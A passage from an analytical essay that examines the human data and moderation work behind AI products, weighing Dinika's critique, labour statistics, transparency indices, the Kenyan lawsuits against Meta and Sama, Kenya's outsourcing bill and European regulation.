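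In some services sold as AI, however, a person writes the replies. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker interviewed by Koebler, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI company and then started a second job as the human behind supposed AI sex bots. An algorithm told him which persona to adopt, but he typed the messages himself, while customers paid to talk to a machine. His account is good evidence that such services exist, but not that Gemini or ChatGPT works this way.

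The claim is more plausible for moderation, although Dinika concedes that software can do some of the work in widely spoken languages. Bereket Tsegay, a moderator at TikTok's hub in Kenya, spoke Amharic, but his queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages, according to Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026). He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had reported it. Tsegay made the final call on these videos without understanding the language, and a simple program could have applied much the same rule.

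Miceli and colleagues, who include Dinika, write that data workers' tasks account for around 80 percent of the hours spent on AI development, citing a 2019 report by the market research firm Cognilytica. Cognilytica's figure covers more than that. In TechTarget's *Data preparation for machine learning still requires humans*, an account of the firm's findings, the 80 percent is the share of time that businesses spend collecting, cleaning and labelling data for their AI projects, and a chart caption attributes this time to "data scientists and engineers". Cognilytica's *AI Data Engineering Lifecycle Checklist* (2020) repeats the figure and counts jobs such as controlling access to data and putting finished models into use, which few people would call data work in Dinika's sense.

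Outside contractors did only part of the labelling, which was itself only part of the total. TechTarget reports that in 2018 companies spent over $750 million on labelling by their own staff and $150 million on outside services. Contractors therefore received about a sixth of the money, but their workers probably worked a larger share of the hours, since contractors tend to pay less.

Even the broader figure is doubtful. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (2022) traces a similar 80 percent to a 2016 report by the data company CrowdFlower, which gave few details of its method. A 2018 survey with 23,859 responses found that data scientists spent 26 percent of their working time gathering and cleaning data. All these figures predate ChatGPT and describe ordinary business projects, so they can't show how much of a chatbot's development depends on raters.

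### Whether the labour is shrinking

Developers have good reasons to use fewer raters. *RLNVR* (2025) points out that human evaluation is expensive, that raters disagree, and that collecting their choices slows the process down. One alternative is AI-generated feedback, where a model compares the answers, sometimes against written principles. Another is to base rewards on checks that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code runs as it should. Lambert, in a version of his book updated in November 2026, calls this second method the newest type of training and describes human feedback training as now just one component.

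Checkable rewards work only for tasks whose results can be verified. A program can check a sum but can't easily assess whether a condolence letter is tactful, and Lambert still assigns style and subtle preferences to training on human choices or close substitutes for them. People may also have to write the problems and the tests. Automation can therefore remove a large share of routine comparison work while creating demand for people who can write hard physics problems.

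Hiring roughly supports this, but job adverts exaggerate it. The Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) found that one company, Mindrift, posted more than 5,770 adverts for "AI tutors" and similar roles across 62 countries in four months, using only 238 different job titles. Workers who passed the tests often waited unpaid for weeks or months before getting a task. The investigation concluded that companies build up these pools of workers to show clients and investors that they can supply labour at scale. Mindrift replied that it needs a large pool because people work only a few hours a week and clients ask for specialists at short notice. Both explanations could be true, and either would make the number of adverts a poor guide to the amount of work.

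The sociologist Antonio Casilli doubts there has been much of a shift. He told the Pulitzer Center that in more than ten years of research he had often met data workers with master's degrees and doctorates, whom companies hired to train very basic systems. On his account, companies have started to advertise qualifications that their workers already had. But the tasks do seem to have changed. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 platforms since 2017, described moving from simple labelling to marking objects in three dimensions. She added that workers with PhDs get the same pay as everyone else.

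Qualifications have not protected raters in the United States from lower pay or layoffs either. GlobalLogic's super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate. The early ones earned $28 to $32 an hour, but Outlook Business reports that the company later hired others through contractors at $18 to $22. GlobalLogic laid off about 200 raters in September 2025, and those who remained feared that they were training their own replacement. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36 percent of respondents believed that they were training theirs.

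Layoffs at one contractor don't show that the whole workforce is shrinking. The Conversation's *An AI job boom?* (2026) describes it as growing, with banks, insurers, hospitals and governments now among the customers. Because companies are building more AI systems for more purposes, the number of data workers could easily rise even as human labour becomes a smaller share of the work behind each chatbot. There is better evidence that the type of work is changing than that the workforce is growing or shrinking.

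The American raters complicate a critique centred on the Global South. Respondents to the US survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Subcontracting and weak bargaining power explain their position better than colonial history does. But companies also still recruit in the Global South. South Africa ranked third among countries for Mindrift's advertisements, and Mindrift's sister platform was still recruiting ordinary annotators in India and Cape Town in June 2025. Casilli says most data workers live in the Global South.

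Mindrift sets its rates partly by the local cost of living, so a South African physicist can earn less than an American one for correcting the same answer. Dinika's objection to the local-wage defence is stronger here than for office jobs in Nairobi, because the two physicists work from home, for the same company, on the same task.

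## The call for supply-chain transparency and the responses to it

Dinika wants technology companies to be more open about the work behind their products, but he also wants binding rules for them. The two physicists on Mindrift, for example, can compare their pay only if someone tells each what the other earns.

### Dinika's proposals

In the Noema essay, Dinika calls on companies to disclose how they moderate content and proposes an independent body to police the companies. Its members would include former data workers, ethicists, mental health professionals and human rights experts. The body could inspect workplaces without warning, set industry-wide standards and penalise companies that broke them. Workers could report abuses to it without fear of retaliation.

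He would also make regular counselling mandatory. Workers would see therapists trained in this kind of trauma, in their own language, and could keep seeing them after leaving the job. The Kenyan diagnoses support continuing the counselling, because the illness persisted after the job ended. Dinika also asks the public to question companies on their own platforms, consider boycotts and support politicians who care about digital labour.

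Disclosure can show how workers are treated but, unlike enforceable standards, doesn't require companies to treat them better. If OpenAI had published the take-home pay of Sama's labellers in 2021, readers would have learned how low it was, but nobody would have had to raise it. A legal minimum could have forced a rise, though an inspector would still have needed the payslips to enforce it. Boycotts need disclosure too, because users can't avoid the worst employer without knowing which one it is.

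The proposal is vague about enforcement. Dinika does not say which government would give the independent body its powers. A Kenyan agency could inspect Sama's office in Nairobi, but it would struggle to fine a client in California or inspect a freelancer's home. The essay also sets no minimum for pay, although Dinika recommends one in *Trapped in the Matrix*.

### How a trauma cap would work

Dinika proposes a "trauma cap", which he compares to the limits on radiation exposure for nuclear workers. Moderators would switch to milder material once they had seen a certain amount of disturbing content. A video of extreme violence would count more towards the cap than a spam post. Moderators would also get compulsory breaks after particularly bad items, a limit on consecutive days spent moderating disturbing content, and annual "trauma leave".

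An employer could do this by giving each type of content a weight, w, and counting the number of items, n, that a moderator sees:

exposure = n1w1 + n2w2 + n3w3 + ...

Suppose, for illustration, that a video of a killing scores 10 points, everything else scores nothing, and the daily cap is 100. At Sama's required pace of 576 items a shift, a moderator would see about 29 such videos, worth 290 points, if they made up 5 percent of the queue. The moderator would have to stop after the tenth of these, about a third of the way through the shift.

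The cap limits how much each person sees but not how much there is to review. Sama hired about 20 Tigrinya speakers in the first two years of the war. In this example, they would take in 5,800 points a day between them, so the company would need 58 people to stay within the cap. It would have to find 38 more Tigrinya readers, leave posts unreviewed, or rely on software.

Measuring moderators' exposure is harder than adding it up. A nuclear worker's badge records radiation in standard units, but trauma has no unit, and the same video can affect two people very differently. Footage of a bombing in Tigray should have counted as more exposure for Abrha than for a colleague from South Africa. To adjust for this, Sama would have needed to know his history, and many moderators already doubt that what they tell a counsellor stays private. Software would also have to judge each item before a moderator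 saw it, and its judgments are least reliable in the languages with the fewest moderators.

Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure is associated with higher distress, which gives some support to the idea of a cap but does not show what level of exposure is safe. Any limit would be partly a guess. That is no reason to reject a cap, since radiation limits also depend to some extent on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

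Employers would have an incentive to set the weights too low, and workers might go along with it if milder work cost them a bonus, as it did Sama's labellers. A cap would need outsiders to set the weights and a guarantee that pay would not fall. Limiting the hours anyone spends on graphic material would be a simpler start, since an inspector could check that from work logs. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Du and Okolo (2025) make the looser suggestion that companies should let workers ask for reassignment from harmful tasks. This would have helped Ranta after her sister's death, if her boss had been obliged to agree.

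### What keeps the supply chain hidden

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva used public sources to identify at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher. Workers, too, may not know which companies they are working for. Du and Okolo cite an investigation which found that Kenyan labellers on Remotasks didn't know it belonged to Scale AI, a large American supplier of training data.

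Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to learn about working conditions from the workers. Dinika found that workers still feared legal action after leaving the job, and many of the people he and his colleagues interviewed insisted on anonymity. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union sought information another way, by asking their employers for the personal data held on them. One of them, Kauna Malgwi, was entitled to hers under European law because Sama has an office in the Netherlands, according to a researcher quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama sent her incomplete data, including only part of the non-disclosure agreement.

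Some buyers look for secrecy when they choose suppliers. Amazon screens the labelling companies it recommends to its cloud customers for cybersecurity and for whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon checks how these companies treat their employees.

Companies do have trade secrets to protect. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google moved to cut ties with the supplier, reportedly to stop Meta from learning about its strategy. Instructions to labellers can reveal what a developer is trying to build, so trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold them. It is a poor reason to withhold a contractor's name, the country where it operates or its lowest hourly rate, which reveal much less.

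### What companies disclose

Google has told the public little about the workers behind Gemini. According to Silva, it refused in 2025 to say which annotation services it used for its AI models. Most of what outsiders know about GlobalLogic's raters, including their employer, location and pay, comes from the workers, a union and journalists. Outsiders know less about Google's other suppliers and cannot say how many people have worked on Gemini. OpenAI disclosed more in 2022, when it said how many contractors it had hired for InstructGPT.

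The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a wider comparison. A foundation model is a large model on which developers build products such as chatbots. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, three of which deal directly with data that people create for a model:

- *New human-generated data sources*: the developer's five largest sources of such data.
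- *Instructions for data generation*: what the developer told the people who produced it.
- *Data laborer practices*: how those people are paid, where they are and what protections they have.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the index's organisers made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may account for part of the fall. But Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had once published. Of the six developers in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the most open in 2023 to the least open in 2025.

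These totals are a poor guide to openness about labour. A developer that reveals nothing about pay, location or protections loses only one point. In the 2024 edition, several companies improved their labour disclosure by stating that they used no human labour to create training data. That is useful to know, but it does not help people who do the work elsewhere. The 2025 indicators also cover only the five largest sources. OpenAI's contract with Sama was small, so a developer could answer fully without mentioning a similar contract. The index does not cover moderators who work only on social media.

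Many companies rely on codes of conduct. Amazon told Silva that its Supply Chain Standards require safe conditions and respect for workers, and Google has guidelines for the ethical sourcing of data work. Microsoft assessed its AI supply chain and identified risks of low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions. Appen and Scale AI say their workers earn at least the local minimum wage.

Outsiders can rarely check these promises. Fairwork, which rates labour platforms on pay, contracts and other conditions, had assessed four of Silva's 30 suppliers, and all scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage. Scale AI called the method too subjective. Some criteria may be subjective, but whether a supplier guarantees the minimum wage is a matter of fact. Four suppliers are too few to judge the industry, but they show that having a large client with a code does not ensure good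 conditions.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union. The company said it did so because he had bullied and coerced colleagues. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, his claims include union-busting, forced labour and human trafficking, on the grounds that misleading job adverts drew people into content moderation. Sama denies the allegations.

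Motaung wants compensation for current and former staff and an independent human rights audit. He also wants the court to give outsourced moderators the same pay scale and health care as Meta's employees. This would go much further than anything in Dinika's essay, because it would base their pay on Meta's wages instead of local ones.

A second group, which grew from 43 moderators to 185, sued over the mass dismissals at Sama in early 2023. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

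Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not registered in the country, and that it had never employed the moderators. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected the first argument in both cases. Dinika reasonably called the ruling "a significant step forward", but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the moderators' conditions. Motaung's lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement.

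The cases have moved slowly since. Perrigo (2024), in *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*, thought that both would probably go to trial in 2025. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in Motaung's case, delaying a trial again. Meanwhile, Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former moderators have claimed 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million each. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation in Kenya, was still calling for compensation and an investigation of the companies.

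The location of the work mattered in a separate case about hate speech during the war in Tigray. According to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, the High Court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. This reasoning helps people who sue while the work is there, but it also gives a company a reason to keep moderation work out of countries where it fears being sued.

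### Kenya's outsourcing bill and the threat to jobs

At a public meeting in December 2024, President William Ruto told Sama's representative that the government had changed the law so that "nobody will take you to court again". He said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. The law had not changed. The bill he was describing would make the outsourcing company answer for its employees' claims and stop those employees from suing the client, so workers could still sue Sama but not Meta.

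TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill as a way to stop outsourcing companies from evading responsibility, and quotes a lawyer who worries that it could deter them. This account is accurate but incomplete, because a worker who can sue only the contractor loses the chance to sue the client, which has more money and sets the price of the contract. The Senate's majority leader, who drafted the bill, said the industry had asked for the change, but Meta denied advocating for it.

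The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. In June 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge by the Oversight Lab and 35 others as premature (The Star, 2026). The bill was before the National Assembly the following month, Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. (A different act with the same name, which Ruto signed in December 2024, mainly concerned banking and business standards.) Mercy Mutemi, the workers' lawyer, expects the existing cases to survive even if the bill passes, because they rest on constitutional rights. She agrees that Kenyan employment law needs updating for platform workers, but says this bill gives them no protection.

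Supporters of the bill fear that stricter rules will drive jobs away, and they have some evidence. Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the first lawsuit. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The layoffs show how many jobs can depend on one client, but not that regulation drove the client away. Kenya had passed no tough new law, and its government was promoting a bill to please the industry.

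Contractors in rich countries also lose clients. American raters at Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended its contract, which provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, saying it wanted to be more efficient. The higher pay may not have been a reason, but other contractors could easily conclude that raising wages is risky.

Mutemi rejects the idea that development has to come "at the expense of exploitation" and says Kenya can have more jobs and better ones. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't stop a client from leaving Kenya. Leaving may not protect the client for long, though. Du and Okolo report that Meta now also faces lawsuits in Ghana over conditions at Majorel. They suggest binding African Union rules, which would make it harder for companies to play African countries off against each other.

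### Rules in the countries that buy the work

Another answer to the relocation problem is to regulate the buyer. A company that must check for abuses wherever its suppliers operate can't escape that duty by moving the work from Nairobi to Accra. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive follows this approach. Lawmakers have since weakened it, but Silva expects it to cover the big technology companies. It would require them to look for abuses and deal with them, but it wouldn't set a wage or stop a developer from replacing the workers with software.

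Other European rules do less for workers in Africa. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models and requires documentation from developers, but it sets no pay or safety standards for the people who label data. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI were slightly more transparent than others, mostly about matters such as usage policies. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, applies to platform work in the EU, so it could help a freelancer who labels images in Berlin but not one in Nairobi.

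The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, has been developing a binding convention on platform work that could cover labellers in any country that ratifies it. It might not help people with ordinary employment contracts at companies like Sama. Silva also wants governments to use their position as customers. A ministry buying a chatbot could ask who did the data work and on what terms, without waiting for a new law.

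### Workers' organisations and Dinika's influence

Much of the pressure for change came from workers and began before Dinika's essay. Motaung's case started in 2022. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed what became the African Content Moderators Union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One of its leaders, Richard Mathenge, believes he lost his job as a team leader because of his union activities. Dinika reports that officials told the moderators to join the postal and telecommunications workers' union. He also heard rumours that senior officials wanted bribes to register the new union, but offers no proof.

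Labellers have organised separately through Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Its president, Joan Kinyua, whom the Pulitzer Center interviewed, joined Mutemi and a moderators' representative in August 2025 to oppose the outsourcing bill (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Outside Africa, workers at Covalen in Dublin, whose jobs include training AI for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay.

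Research organisations have made parts of the same argument. The ODI, a British data institute, argues that the invisibility of data work makes it harder to debate and set good practice, and describes new standards for transparency. Silva wants companies to name their suppliers and disclose working conditions. Du and Okolo want mental health support, bargaining rights and a role for data workers in oversight. Brookings discloses that Meta, Google and Amazon are among its donors, but the commentary still criticises them.

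Dinika's influence is easiest to trace through the Data Workers' Inquiry. He co-edited the collection that includes *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary with Mathenge about how the union began. Silva cites the Inquiry, as do Du and Okolo, but it is a joint project and neither publication discusses Dinika by name. Their demands for disclosure and worker representation resemble his, but unions and lawyers were making similar demands before he published the essay. The trauma cap is more clearly his own, and neither publication recommends it.
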